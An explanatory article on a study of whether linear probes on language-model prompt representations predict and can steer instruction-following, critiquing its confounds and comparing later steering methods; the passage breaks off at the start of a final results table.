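# A linear direction in prompt representations that predicts and steers instruction-following

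## What the study asked and how it was set up

A large language model follows instructions when its response satisfies the constraints in a user's request, such as avoiding a word, ending with a given sentence, or writing a set number of paragraphs. Models that write fluently still break such constraints, including simple and unambiguous ones. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs “know” internally when they follow instructions?*, asked whether this failure can be detected inside the model before it writes a word. The authors, from Apple, the University of Cambridge and the University of Pennsylvania, posted the paper in October 2024 and presented it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in April 2025.

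They report three findings. First, a simple classifier using the model's internal state at the end of the prompt predicts well above chance whether the response will follow the instruction. It still works on tasks not in its training data, but does little better than chance on a new kind of instruction. Second, pushing the internal state along the direction the classifier identifies raises the share of compliant responses by two to six percentage points, depending on the model. Third, this direction is more closely related to the wording of a prompt than to the difficulty of the task or the instruction.

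### Hidden states and linear probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each list passes through a stack of layers, 32 in three of the study's four models and 40 in the other. At each position, a layer computes an adjustment from the lists at that position and earlier ones, then adds it to the current list. *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?* (2025) describes this as each block writing to a shared stream that later blocks read. The updated list at one position after one layer is called a hidden state, and in the smaller Llama model it contains 4,096 numbers. After the final layer, the model converts the hidden state at the latest position into a probability for every possible next token.

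Information flows only forward through the text, so the state at the prompt's last token is the first that can draw on the whole prompt.

A linear probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a label from stored hidden states, while the language model itself stays fixed. For a hidden state h the probe computes the score

w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

where w is a list of weights as long as h, and b is a single number that shifts every score up or down. Training adjusts w and b until the states that came before compliant responses tend to score high and the others low. Since w has as many entries as h, it is also a direction in the same space, and the score rises fastest when h moves that way. This is the instruction-following direction. Heo and colleagues call it the "instruction-following dimension", though it is not one of the 4,096 coordinates but a weighted mix of all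 of them.

Heo and colleagues trained their probes for 1,000 passes through the data, using the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.1 to keep the weights small. The dataset has only 500 prompts, and a linear rule with thousands of weights can almost always fit a few hundred examples perfectly, even if the labels are random, so only results on held-out prompts count as evidence. They held prompts out in two ways, by training on 70 of 100 tasks and testing on the other 30, and by leaving out a whole type of instruction.

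The researchers measure the probe's performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen success gets a higher probe score than a randomly chosen failure. Suppose two prompts that led to compliant responses score 2.1 and 0.4, and two that led to failures score 0.9 and −1.3. The success scores higher in three of the four possible success-failure pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.9), so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0.

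AUROC is more informative than plain accuracy here. If a model complies 70% of the time, a rule that always predicts success is 70% accurate, but its AUROC is 0.5, which is chance level. AUROC can only be computed when there are both successes and failures, so Heo and colleagues could not compute it for Phi-3-mini on one instruction type, where the model complied with every prompt.

### Which state, and at what depth

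Two of the paper's terms are easy to misread. Heo and colleagues use "input embedding" for the contextual state at the end of the prompt, after many layers of processing. In most writing on language models, the phrase means a token's entry in a fixed lookup table, which is the same whatever text surrounds it. Their "first token" is the state from which the model produces the first token of its response, not the first token of the prompt. *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (2024) calls this position the "last input token", which is plainer. "Prompt representation" is a safer name for the state itself.

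The study compares three positions. For a prompt of n tokens and a response of m tokens, they are:

| Name in the paper | What the model has processed | What a probe there does |
|---|---|---|
| First token | All n prompt tokens, no response | Forecasts compliance |
| Middle token | The prompt and the first m/2 response tokens | Forecasts from a half-written response |
| Last token | The prompt and all m response tokens | Judges a finished response |

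Only the first of these is relevant to the question in the paper's title, because by the last token the response already contains any violation.

Heo and colleagues took states from layers they call "early", "middle" and "last". These are layers 14, 26 and 32 in the 32-layer models and layers 16, 32 and 40 in the 40-layer model. The "early" layers are therefore 40 to 44% of the way up, a little below the midpoint, and the "middle" layers are about 80% of the way up. The study did not probe the first third of any network, so a result that favours its early layers is not evidence of where the models begin processing the instruction.

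### Where the labels come from

Training a probe requires labeling each response as compliant or not. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called IFEval that automates this labeling. It has 541 prompts, each with at least one instruction from a list of 25 types that a short program can check, such as "write in more than 400 words". They chose programs because they considered human grading slow, costly and hard to reproduce, and thought a language model would bring its own errors and biases as a grader.

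Heo and colleagues chose IFEval for the same reason, and later work supports their choice. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave identical responses to three model judges and found that swapping one judge for another changed a model's score by 5 to 9 points. A probe trained on a judge's scores could learn the judge's scoring tendencies along with the model's behavior.

Programs also misjudge some responses. Zhou and colleagues give the example of an email that must end with "P.S. I do like the cake". If the model puts the sentence in bold, the formatting marks cause a simple text match to fail. They therefore added a "loose" check, which also tests the response with its formatting marks, first line, and last line removed, separately and in every combination, and passes it if any version complies. Heo and colleagues used this loose check. It wrongly passes some responses. For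 example, a response whose only banned word is in the first line passes because the program also tests it without that line.

Strict and loose checks share a further limit. As *LIFT* (2026) points out, IFEval's score does not reflect the main task at all, so an empty resume counts as a success if it contains no banned words.

### IFEval-simple

The original IFEval did not suit a probing experiment because each instruction type comes with its own set of roughly 20 tasks, so instruction type and prompt subject vary together. If most prompts with banned words asked for resumes, most prompts with a fixed ending asked for poems, and the model failed more often on banned words, a probe could score well by detecting resumes.

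Heo and colleagues built a new dataset, IFEval-simple, to break that link. They kept five instruction types that they thought likely to matter in real applications:

- include certain keywords
- avoid certain keywords
- use a keyword a set number of times
- include a minimum number of placeholders in square brackets, such as [address]
- end with an exact sentence

They then had GPT-4 write 100 tasks and paired each instruction type with all 100 to make the 500 prompts. The instruction type now can't be predicted from a prompt's subject.

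That removes one confound but leaves others. Models still comply with some instruction types more often than others, so a probe that covers several types can predict compliance partly by distinguishing the types. The details of an instruction also vary with the task. For example, the required keywords might be "skills" and "career" for a resume, but "syntax" and "code" for a joke about a programmer. Compliance may also correlate with other properties of a response. In a companion study of the original IFEval, *Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?*, Heo, Xiong and colleagues (2025) found that non-compliant responses tend to be longer and that compliance is entangled with how well the model does the task.

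One prompt asks for a software engineer's resume and forbids certain keywords, say "skills" and "career". The smaller Llama model processes the prompt, and the experimenters store the 4,096 numbers at the prompt's last token after layer 14. The model then writes the resume by greedy decoding, always taking the most probable next token. IFEval's program searches the resume for the two words. If neither appears, the label is 1. If either appears, for example in a section headed "Skills", the label is 0. The stored numbers and the label make one training example, so the response affects the example only through the label.

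Greedy decoding removes chance from generation, so the prompt and the model together determine the response. In principle, whether the response follows the instruction is fixed before the first word, and it would be surprising if nothing in the prompt representation correlated with that outcome. The experiment can test whether a rule as simple as a weighted sum predicts the outcome from a single hidden state, and how well that rule generalizes to other kinds of prompts.

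### The models, then and now

The four models are Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat from Meta, released in 2023, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 from Mistral AI and Phi-3-mini-128k-instruct from Microsoft, both released in 2024. The 7B and 13B stand for billions of parameters; Phi-3-mini has 3.8 billion. All were small even at the time. The method reads and later changes hidden states, so it requires open weights, which all four models have.

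Models have become much better at following instructions since the study. In 2023 Zhou and colleagues measured GPT-4 at between 77% and 85% on IFEval, depending on how they counted, and Heo and colleagues put smaller models at around 30 to 40%. In early 2026 Alibaba Cloud, in a comparison published with its Qwen3.5 model, reported 94.8% for GPT-5.2 and 93.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. Model size no longer explains much of the gap, because Qwen reports 95.0% for an open model with 27 billion parameters.

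Models still fail on harder tests. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) found that most models had overfitted to a small set of constraints, and they built a successor test, IFBench, with 58 new constraints. The top score listed on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page in November 2026 was 83.3%. Xu and colleagues spread up to three constraints over a conversation, and the best of the 14 models they tested met every constraint in 48.4% of the tasks checked by a program. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page lists scores of 73.7% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen and 70.8% for GPT-6 Astra on ComplexConstraints, a test of professional requests whose constraints depend on one another.

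The study examines failures on single, familiar constraints, which current frontier models rarely make. Repeating the study on a frontier model would require harder prompts, at least to collect enough failures, since a model with 95% compliance would fail on only about 25 of 500 prompts. Because each IFEval-simple prompt contains one instruction, the dataset can't be used to test whether a probe would find the same kind of signal when a model fails to satisfy several constraints at once.

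### What "knowing internally" means

In their abstract, Heo and colleagues define "knows internally" to mean that a model's representations contain information that correlates with instruction-following success. The model need not use that information or be able to report it, so this condition is much weaker than the ordinary meaning of "know". A hidden state could meet it in uninteresting ways. For example, if some words are harder to avoid than others, a state that merely encodes which words the prompt bans will correlate with success and so count as knowledge.

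Mechanistic Validity's *E02 — Linear Probe*, a guide to interpretability methods, treats high probe accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for the claim that a model uses the information. A research summary from MATS, a training programme in AI safety, warns that linear probes can exploit spurious correlations. Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025), who wrote *Do LLMs know internally when they follow or do not follow instructions?*, do not always keep to their own definition. Their conference poster suggests that models "may possess an inherent ability to predict" whether they will comply. A probe score alone cannot establish this, because the probe makes the prediction, not the model.

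## Predicting compliance before the model answers

The probe ranks prompts well by whether the model will follow their instructions, before the model generates any text. Heo and colleagues tested it on tasks absent from its training data, using five random seeds. With prompt representations from the early layer, the probe's AUROC was 0.77 for Llama-2-7B, 0.83 for Llama-2-13B, 0.74 for Mistral-7B and 0.88 for Phi-3-mini. For Llama-2-7B, this means that the probe scores a prompt the model follows higher than one it doesn't about three times in four.

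| Model | New tasks, before the response | New tasks, halfway through | New tasks, after the response | New instruction type, before the response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.55 |

Layer depth made little difference in three of the models. Their scores before the response fell by 0.03 to 0.05 from the early layer to the last, roughly the spread between seeds. In Phi-3-mini, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.65, mostly after layer 26.

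Halfway through the response, the probe's scores are only a little above chance. Heo and colleagues suggest that the hidden state there mostly concerns the next token. This is plausible, since a middle token can be any word from any part of a resume or a joke, but it also means that the probe does worse at a point where the response may already contain the banned word.

The scores after the response are harder to explain. By then any violation is complete, and a good checker would score close to 1.0. The probe scores between 0.72 and 0.86, slightly below its own forecasts. Heo and colleagues take the similarity of the two sets of scores as a sign that models may already "know" at the start whether they will comply. But it could also mean that both probes pick up something that was in the prompt all along, and that the response adds nothing the probe can use. (A single hidden state may simply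 keep no linear record of whether a certain word appeared 200 tokens earlier.)

### Results on new instruction types

When Heo and colleagues left out each of the five instruction types in turn, the probe's average scores ranged from 0.50 to 0.56. It scored highest on keyword inclusion, with 0.67 in Llama-2-13B and 0.63 in Phi-3-mini at the early layer. It scored between 0.44 and 0.52 on forbidden words, slightly worse than guessing in two of the models. No layer gave consistently better results than the others.

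Four types are not many to generalize from, so Heo and colleagues repeated the test with 23 types (25 in the text of the earlier version), each paired with 20 tasks. The averages stayed near chance, while scores for individual types ranged from 0.12 to 0.94. The extremes probably mean little, because with only 20 prompts per type, some scores may depend on a few failures. If only one prompt in 20 fails, the AUROC depends entirely on where that prompt falls in the ranking, and a probe that guesses at random is as likely to score near 0 or near 1 as near 0.5.

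Heo and colleagues conclude that the models have no "global" instruction-following direction, perhaps because each type of instruction has its own geometry in the space of hidden states. In the introduction to the earlier version of their paper, they wrote that transfer to new tasks showed that the direction "captures a fundamental aspect of instruction adherence", although they already reported in the results section that it did not generalize to new types of instruction. In the introduction to the March 2025 revision, they write that the direction generalizes to unseen tasks, "however not to unseen instruction types".

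### How much the instruction type alone predicts

Transfer to new tasks but not to new types is what one would expect from a probe that recognizes the instruction type and nothing else. Heo and colleagues list the success rates by type in an appendix, and the gaps are wide. For Llama-2-7B, with 100 prompts per type, the rates are:

| Instruction type | Success rate | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
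| Avoid keywords | 0.19 | 19 | 81 |
| End with an exact sentence | 0.24 | 24 | 76 |
| Include placeholders | 0.76 | 76 | 24 |
| Include keywords | 0.79 | 79 | 21 |
| Use a keyword a set number of times | 0.86 | 86 | 14 |

Consider a rule that gives every prompt its type's success rate as a score. It ignores the task, the particular keywords and the model's hidden state. Two prompts of the same type tie under this rule, and each tie counts as half:

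AUROC = P(success scored above failure) + ½ P(tie)

Pairing each of the 284 successes with each of the 216 failures gives 61,344 pairs. In 45,547 of them, the success comes from the type with the higher rate, so the rule ranks the pair correctly. In another 8,050, both prompts are of the same type, so they tie and the pair counts as half. The rule therefore scores (45,547 + 4,025) / 61,344, or about 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the probe.

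The same calculation gives about 0.85 for Llama-2-13B, 0.79 for Mistral-7B and 0.91 for Phi-3-mini. In every model, the type-only rule matches or beats the best score that Heo and colleagues report for new tasks, at any layer and any position. Their paper does not make this comparison; the calculation is this reference's own. The margins, between 0.02 and 0.05, are too small to show that the rule is reliably better than the probe. Still, the rule needs only a table of five numbers to do about as well as thousands of weights trained on the model's hidden states.

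The rule has a slight advantage because its rates come from all 100 tasks, including those in the test set. But even if rates from a smaller sample put the two hardest types in the wrong order, the rule's AUROC for Llama-2-7B would fall by less than 0.01.

The probe can very likely recognize the instruction type, because prompts that forbid words are worded differently from prompts that ask for a closing sentence, whatever the task, and the prompt representation draws on all of that wording. A probe that had learned only to recognize the type would transfer to new tasks, since the same five types appear there. It would score 0.5 on a type left out of training, because all the prompts in that test are of one type. Access to the finished response would not improve its predictions either, since the type was already in the prompt.

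Heo and colleagues also report that successes and failures on new tasks separate clearly when the prompt representations are plotted using principal components analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most without using any labels. This evidence has the same weakness. The plot covers the three keyword types, and in Llama-2-7B, 81 of the 116 failures on those types come from forbidden words, while 165 of the 184 successes come from the other two. A plot that separated forbidden-word prompts from the rest would therefore seem to separate failures from successes.

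### One probe or five

The objection depends on how Heo and colleagues trained and tested the probe. If they trained one probe on all five types and computed one AUROC over all the test prompts, the type alone could produce their scores. If they trained and tested a separate probe for each type and averaged the results, the type could not explain the scores, because the type-only rule gives every prompt within a type the same score and so has an AUROC of 0.5. A probe that reached 0.77 would then be detecting something else.

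The paper does not make clear whether one probe covers all five instruction types or each type has its own, but most of it suggests a single pooled probe. It describes splitting the data by task and mentions no split by type. It also pairs every type with the same tasks, a precaution that matters mainly when one probe covers several types. The direction later used for steering comes from a probe trained on the whole dataset. Phi-3-mini also complied with every keyword-frequency prompt, so a separate probe for that type would have had no failures to learn from. The paper marks this gap in its results for new types but not in its results for new tasks.

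However, Heo and colleagues describe a probe for a single instruction type, though possibly only as an illustration. They write that the probes do well on new tasks "when the instruction type remains consistent", and give the example of a probe trained on prompts that forbid keywords in resumes and nutrition advice, then applied to the same kind of instruction in a fitness plan.

A pooled probe might detect more than the type, but the pooled score is a poor way to find out. Only 13% of the success-failure pairs for Llama-2-7B are of the same type, so the other 87% largely determine the score. If the type-only rule also ranked every same-type pair correctly, its AUROC would rise only from 0.81 to 0.87.

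Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, found a more extreme version of the problem in software that predicts whether an AI agent will fail. In their example, an agent attempted two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these success rates scores 0.90 over all 20 attempts but 0.50 within either task, because it gives every attempt at the same task the same score. In their larger collections of agent runs, more than 99.93% of pairs compared runs from different combinations of agent and task. A predictor based only on task difficulty scored up to 0.945 overall but 0.500 within tasks. Monitors that used the early part of a run scored only 0.50 to 0.55 within tasks.

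Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues argue that knowing which tasks are hard helps in deciding where to allocate computation, but that stopping a particular run requires evidence about that run. In their simulations, stopping runs early became worthwhile only when the AUROC within tasks reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93. The same reasoning applies to Heo and colleagues' suggestion that a system could intervene before the response begins. If the signal mostly reflects instruction type, a developer could get the same benefit without access to the model's hidden states by adding an extra check to every prompt that forbids certain words.

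### Controls that would decide it

The most direct test is to compute the AUROC separately within each instruction type, on new tasks, for a probe that has seen that type in training. Heo and colleagues report within-type scores only for types the probe has not seen. Scores near 0.5 would mean that the pooled result came from recognizing the instruction type, while scores near 0.8 would largely confirm the paper's interpretation. The dataset is small for this test. Llama-2-7B avoided the forbidden words in 19 of 100 prompts, so a test set of 30 would contain about six successes. Rotating the test set through all 100 tasks would give a steadier estimate.

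A second control would train a classifier on only the words of the prompt, using the same split. It would also account for differences within an instruction type, such as some keywords being harder to avoid than others. If this classifier predicted compliance as well as the probe, the hidden states would add no useful information beyond what is already in the prompt's text.

*Do LLMs estimate uncertainty well in instruction-following?*, a companion paper that Heo and Xiong's team posted on the same day in October 2024, comes closer to the within-type test. It tests whether a model's confidence can distinguish responses that follow an instruction from those that don't. The probes were applied to ready-made responses, so their scores are not forecasts, but the scores are averaged over instruction types, so recognizing the type gives no advantage. The probes scored 0.72 to 0.79 on an easy set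 of responses, 0.51 to 0.58 on a hard set, and 0.61 to 0.72 on a more realistic set. Hidden states therefore contain some information about compliance beyond the instruction type, at least once a response exists. This information is weaker than the pooled scores would suggest, although the two experiments differ in too many ways for the gap to measure the effect of type.

Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, ran both kinds of control on reasoning problems. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and passes each token through the same layers four times. Kirin's probe used the hidden states from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, excluding responses that had already stated an answer. On a synthetic logic task, the probe predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probability the model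 gave to its own tokens.

Most of that lead disappeared on 1,164 further questions, where a stronger baseline combining token probabilities with simple features of the question did about as well as the probe. Adding the hidden states to this baseline raised the AUROC by about 0.05, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish the increase from zero.

Kirin then compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. In 73 such pairs, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time. This is decent evidence of a signal beyond difficulty, but the sample is small, and the same test was inconclusive on a set of school maths problems and on a second version of the model. A language model that Kirin trained on the visible text of the same 48 tokens also predicted correctness about as well as the probe.

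Heo and colleagues could not have run this same-question comparison because they used greedy decoding, which gives only one response per prompt. Sampling several responses would make the comparison possible, but the prompt representation would be the same for all of them, so it could predict how often the model complies but not which responses comply.

### Forecasts from the prompt in maths and code

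The best evidence that a prompt representation holds more than the prompt's surface features comes from outside instruction-following. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on hidden states at the end of the prompt to predict whether models would solve maths and coding problems. They compared the probes with two text-only baselines. One used only the problem's length in words, and the other used TF-IDF, which weights word counts to favour words found in few problems.

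In maths, the probes usually beat the baselines by a wide margin. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with greedy decoding, the probe scored 0.84, against 0.64 for TF-IDF and 0.61 for length. These figures are averages over three datasets, so distinguishing harder datasets from easier ones could not raise the probe's score. However, for the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B, also with greedy decoding, length alone scored 0.73 and the probe 0.68.

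In coding, the text baseline came much closer to the probe. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe scored 0.90 and TF-IDF scored 0.84. For a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, TF-IDF was slightly ahead, at 0.83 against 0.81. An AUROC of 0.8 or 0.9 must therefore be compared with the baseline to tell whether hidden states have a real advantage or almost none.

Lugoloobi and colleagues also checked whether the probes were just detecting problems that people find hard. They used competition problems with difficulty ratings based on secondary-school students' results. Probes predicted those ratings closely, with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 (1.0 would be a perfect match in order). They predicted the models' own success rates less well, at 0.40 to 0.64, but better than TF-IDF, at 0.25 to 0.47. Probes trained on a model's own results also predicted its failures better than the human ratings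 did. So these prompt representations contain information about what is hard for that model, which is close to what Heo and colleagues claim for instructions.

That makes their reading plausible, but it does not replace the missing control. Lugoloobi and colleagues had 6,000 training problems in their largest dataset, while Heo and colleagues had at most 350 training prompts. Lugoloobi and colleagues also did not test whether a probe trained on maths works on code. Even if the pooled scores in IFEval-simple mostly reflect type recognition, they would still meet the paper's weak definition of "knowing".

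The forecasts also get worse when a model reasons at length before it answers. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI with adjustable reasoning effort, on the maths problems. Raising the effort from low to high increased the model's success rate from 87% to 92% but lowered the linear probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. A small nonlinear classifier still reached 0.76 at high effort, so the representations still contained much of the information, but in a form the linear probe could not extract.

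## Steering the model along the direction

A direction that predicts compliance need not have any influence on it. To test for an influence, Heo and colleagues changed the prompt representation and checked whether the responses changed with it. The edit is a single addition:

R_updated = R_original + αD

R_original is the prompt representation at the model's last layer. D is the instruction-following direction from a probe that Heo and colleagues trained on all of IFEval-simple. α sets how far the representation moves along D. They chose α using 10% of the data, with values from 0.1 to 0.3. D is the same for every prompt, whatever its instruction asks for.

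To test steering, Heo and colleagues had each model write new responses and ran IFEval's program on them. As a control, they also pushed the state in random directions. The probe's own score can't show whether steering works, because if D holds the probe's weights w, adding αD always raises the score by α(w₁² + w₂² + … + w_d²). That amount is positive and the same for every prompt, even if the model's response doesn't change.

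| Model | Unsteered | Random direction | Steered along D | Gain over unsteered | Gain over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

Random pushes lowered the success rate in all four models, by as much as eight points in Phi-3-mini, so a push of this size does not help in just any direction. But comparing D with random directions overstates the benefit of D, because part of the gap is damage from the random push. Steering along D raised the success rate by two to six points over the unsteered model, which is the stricter comparison.

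Heo and colleagues also tried the reverse direction. If D worked like a dial for compliance, turning it the other way should do more harm than a random push. It gave success rates of 0.54 and 0.60, which did not differ significantly from those for random directions. So the evidence for a causal role comes only from pushing forwards. (A real drop of two or three points could easily go unnoticed in a dataset this small.)

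### How much the gain is worth

On 500 prompts, a two-point gain is about ten responses. The standard error of a single success rate is √(0.57 × 0.43 / 500), or about 2.2 points, and for the difference between two independent rates it is about 3.1 points. Even Mistral's six-point gain is only about two standard errors from zero.

However, the steered and unsteered runs use the same prompts, so a paired comparison is fairer, and its result depends on how many responses changed in each direction. Heo and colleagues track this with two measures. Conversion is the share of failures that steering turns into successes, and preservation is the share of successes that survive it. The two determine the new success rate:

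new rate = preservation × old rate + conversion × (1 − old rate)

Llama-2-7B started with 284 successes and 216 failures. If steering preserved every success, it would need to turn only about 10 failures, or 5%, into successes for a two-point gain. That would be strong evidence of an effect, at 10/√10 ≈ 3.2 standard errors. If steering preserved 90% of the successes, it would lose about 28 of them and need to convert about 38 failures for the same gain. The gain would then be only 10/√66 ≈ 1.2 standard errors, which could easily be noise.

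All four models improved, by 3.75 points on average, which counts in the method's favour. If the four runs were independent, this gain would be about 2.5 standard errors even without pairing. The runs share the same prompts, so the true figure is somewhat lower. A small real effect on these prompts is still more likely than none.

It is less clear whether the gain would carry over to other prompts, because Heo and colleagues fitted D to the same prompts on which they tested it. This matters less for steering than for prediction, because a probe can memorise 500 labels, while steering applies the same shift to every prompt and so can't correct each one separately. They also tried a version with held-out data and describe it as "slightly worse", without giving numbers. Since the whole gain is two points, that could mean most of it is gone.

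Choosing α on ten percent of the data, or 50 prompts, also adds some noise. A success rate over 50 prompts has a standard error of about seven points, which is larger than any of the gains, so the best α on this sample may not be the best overall.

Steering could also raise compliance by making the text worse. For example, a short, nonsensical response will usually avoid the words "skills" and "career". To check for this, Heo and colleagues had GPT-4 score each response from 0 to 9 on the task alone, and they report the quality ratio, the share of compliant responses that score above 7. They conclude that steering does not reduce quality.

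The quality ratio catches nonsense that passes the check, but it leaves out responses that fail, so it misses any damage to them. Suppose 300 of 500 responses comply and 270 of those are good, a quality ratio of 0.90. If steering made 30 good responses that had failed the check pass it, and turned another 30 failing responses into gibberish that still failed, the success rate and the quality ratio would both rise. Counting good responses over all 500 prompts and reporting compliance separately would avoid this problem.

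### What an edit at the last layer can change

Later positions can draw on an edited state only in the layers above it. The last layer has none above it, so an edit there directly affects only the choice of the next token. To score the possible next tokens, the model multiplies the final state by its unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Adding αD changes those scores by roughly

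W_U · αD

The formula is approximate because most models rescale the state just before this multiplication.

If the edit happens once, at the end of the prompt, it can directly change only the first token of the response. For example, if "Here" scores 12.0 and "Sure" scores 11.7, a push that takes 0.1 from "Here" and adds 0.4 to "Sure" puts "Sure" ahead by 12.1 to 11.9. Greedy decoding then picks "Sure" and continues from it, perhaps producing a quite different resume. If "Here" still scores highest, the whole response stays the same. The random pushes lowered Phi-3-mini's score by eight points, so they must have altered at least 40 responses in 500. With a single edit, all of those would have to start with a different token.

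If the edit happens at every step, it acts as a nearly constant bias on word choice. That could plausibly help with placeholders by making square brackets more likely. It is poorly suited to keywords, because the bias is the same for a prompt that requires "skills" and one that forbids it.

Heo and colleagues describe the edit as a change to the prompt representation, which suggests that they made it once, but the formula also fits repeated edits. Comparing the steered and unsteered responses would show which they did. If the two open with the same token and diverge later, they must have applied the edit more than once.

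The first word of a response can account for nearly all of steering's effect on accuracy, whether accuracy rises or falls. In *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference in Language*, Xie (2025) steered Google's Gemma-2-9B on maths problems, using the average difference between its hidden states with and without worked examples in the prompt. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, steering raised accuracy from 22% to 59%, and the steered responses consistently began with "First". Starting the response with "First", without steering, gave 58%. On another set, SVAMP, steering lowered accuracy from 65% to 56%, and supplying "First" lowered it to 57%.

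When Xie steered the instruction-tuned version of the model to write JSON, a data format, every response began with "fastjson" and 98% complied. Supplying "fastjson" as a prompt worked less well. Xie applied the steering about four-fifths of the way up the network, so later layers could still process the change.

He, Zhao and colleagues (*SAIF*, 2025) steered at the last layer, as Heo and colleagues did, but built a different set of directions for each instruction. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a hidden state as a small number of active features from tens of thousands. For each instruction, they compared 800 pairs of prompts, one with the instruction and one without, and worded the instruction in six ways that included several languages. They picked the 15 features that the instruction switched on most often and added them to the hidden state in proportion to their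 usual strength.

The study steered the models with features instead of a written instruction, so it does not measure whether steering helps when the prompt also contains the instruction. The steered models fully followed the instruction in a little over 30% of cases. For translation into French, steering with one feature did not work. Performance peaked at 15 features and declined as the number approached 30. A looser score, which also counts responses that show some understanding of the instruction, fell from 0.64 when steering at the last layer to 0.33 one layer earlier. Steering at still earlier layers produced repetitive, irrelevant text.

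These results fit the idea that a last-layer edit mainly biases the model toward certain words. One of the strongest features for the French instruction raises the scores of "French", "France" and "Paris". In an example that He and colleagues count as a partial success, the output introduces a French translation but continues in broken English. It is apparently easier to make the word "French" more likely than to make the model translate.

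Heo and colleagues steered at the last layer, even though their probes predicted compliance better from earlier layers, especially in Phi-3-mini. By the time the steering is applied, the model has finished processing the prompt. A gain therefore shows that D can shift the output towards compliance, but not that the model relies on D to determine its response.

### A separate vector for each instruction

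A single direction that worked for all instructions would let a developer steer the model without knowing what the user had asked for. But the probe failed on new instruction types, so there is little reason to expect steering along the direction to work on them. The main alternative is to build a separate vector for each instruction.

*Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering* (by researchers at ETH Zürich and Microsoft) does this by taking the same request with and without the instruction, such as a question about Lionel Messi with and without a demand for JSON. For N pairs, with h⁺ᵢ the state at the end of the prompt that has the instruction and hᵢ the state at the end of the one that doesn't, the direction is

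v = (1/N) Σ (h⁺ᵢ − hᵢ), u = v / ‖v‖

The steering strength depends on the hidden state. If z̄ is the average value of h⁺·u over the prompts with the instruction, the method adds (z̄ − h·u)u to each hidden state h. A state whose component along u already equals the average doesn't change, and one that falls short moves just far enough to reach it. The method does this at one layer and at every token position, so later layers can process the change and the instruction keeps its influence as the response gets longer.

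This vector also differs from a probe's weights. If compliant and non-compliant states have averages μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance Σ, this vector is μ₁ − μ₀, while the best linear classifier points along Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀). The classifier gives less weight to directions in which the states vary a lot for other reasons. That helps it predict compliance, but pushing a state along its weights may not move the state towards where the compliant states lie.

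The ETH Zürich and Microsoft team's vectors raised compliance with format instructions from about 10% to about 30% when the prompt did not include the instruction. When it did, the models already complied 60% to 90% of the time without steering, and the vectors noticeably improved compliance in two of the four models. GPT-4o judged the overall quality of each response, compliant or not, by answering five yes/no questions about it. Quality fell slightly in three of the models when the instruction was present, and a few responses became repetitive or nonsensical.

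Two of the team's difficulties bear directly on IFEval-simple. First, some instructions require the response to end with an exact sentence, and a vector averaged over many different sentences cannot encode the particular one a prompt requires. Second, the vectors the team built for instructions to avoid a word made that word more likely. They found this by multiplying each vector by the unembedding matrix and checking which tokens' scores rose most. They solved this second problem by building a vector for including the word and subtracting it. Each word needed its own vector, built from as few as 20 examples.

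The same check on D would take one matrix multiplication, and for a last-layer edit it would show almost directly what the edit does. It could also show whether D is consistently related to keywords, which are the subject of three of the five instruction types in IFEval-simple. Xie found that the most active sparse-autoencoder features were nearly the same with and without an instruction to include a word, and could not steer that behaviour with a single feature.

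### Varying the strength

Even a good vector may need a different strength at different points in a response. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) measured how a written instruction changes hidden states by running the same response through the model with and without the instruction in the prompt, then subtracting one set of states from the other. Unlike a push of constant strength, the instruction changed the states strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others.

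They therefore trained a small function to set the strength at each token from the state itself:

h_new = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · z

Here z is the steering vector, and w and b are the parameters of a small probe that sets how much of z to add. Heyman and Vandeputte trained one such function for each instruction, using responses that passed the compliance check. They tested the functions on format and language instructions from IFEval and reran the mean-difference method for comparison. The table gives compliance in percent with the instruction in the prompt, and in brackets a coherence score out of 100 from GPT-4.1 mini.

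| Model | Instruction alone | With mean-difference vector | With token-specific strength |
|---|---|---|---|
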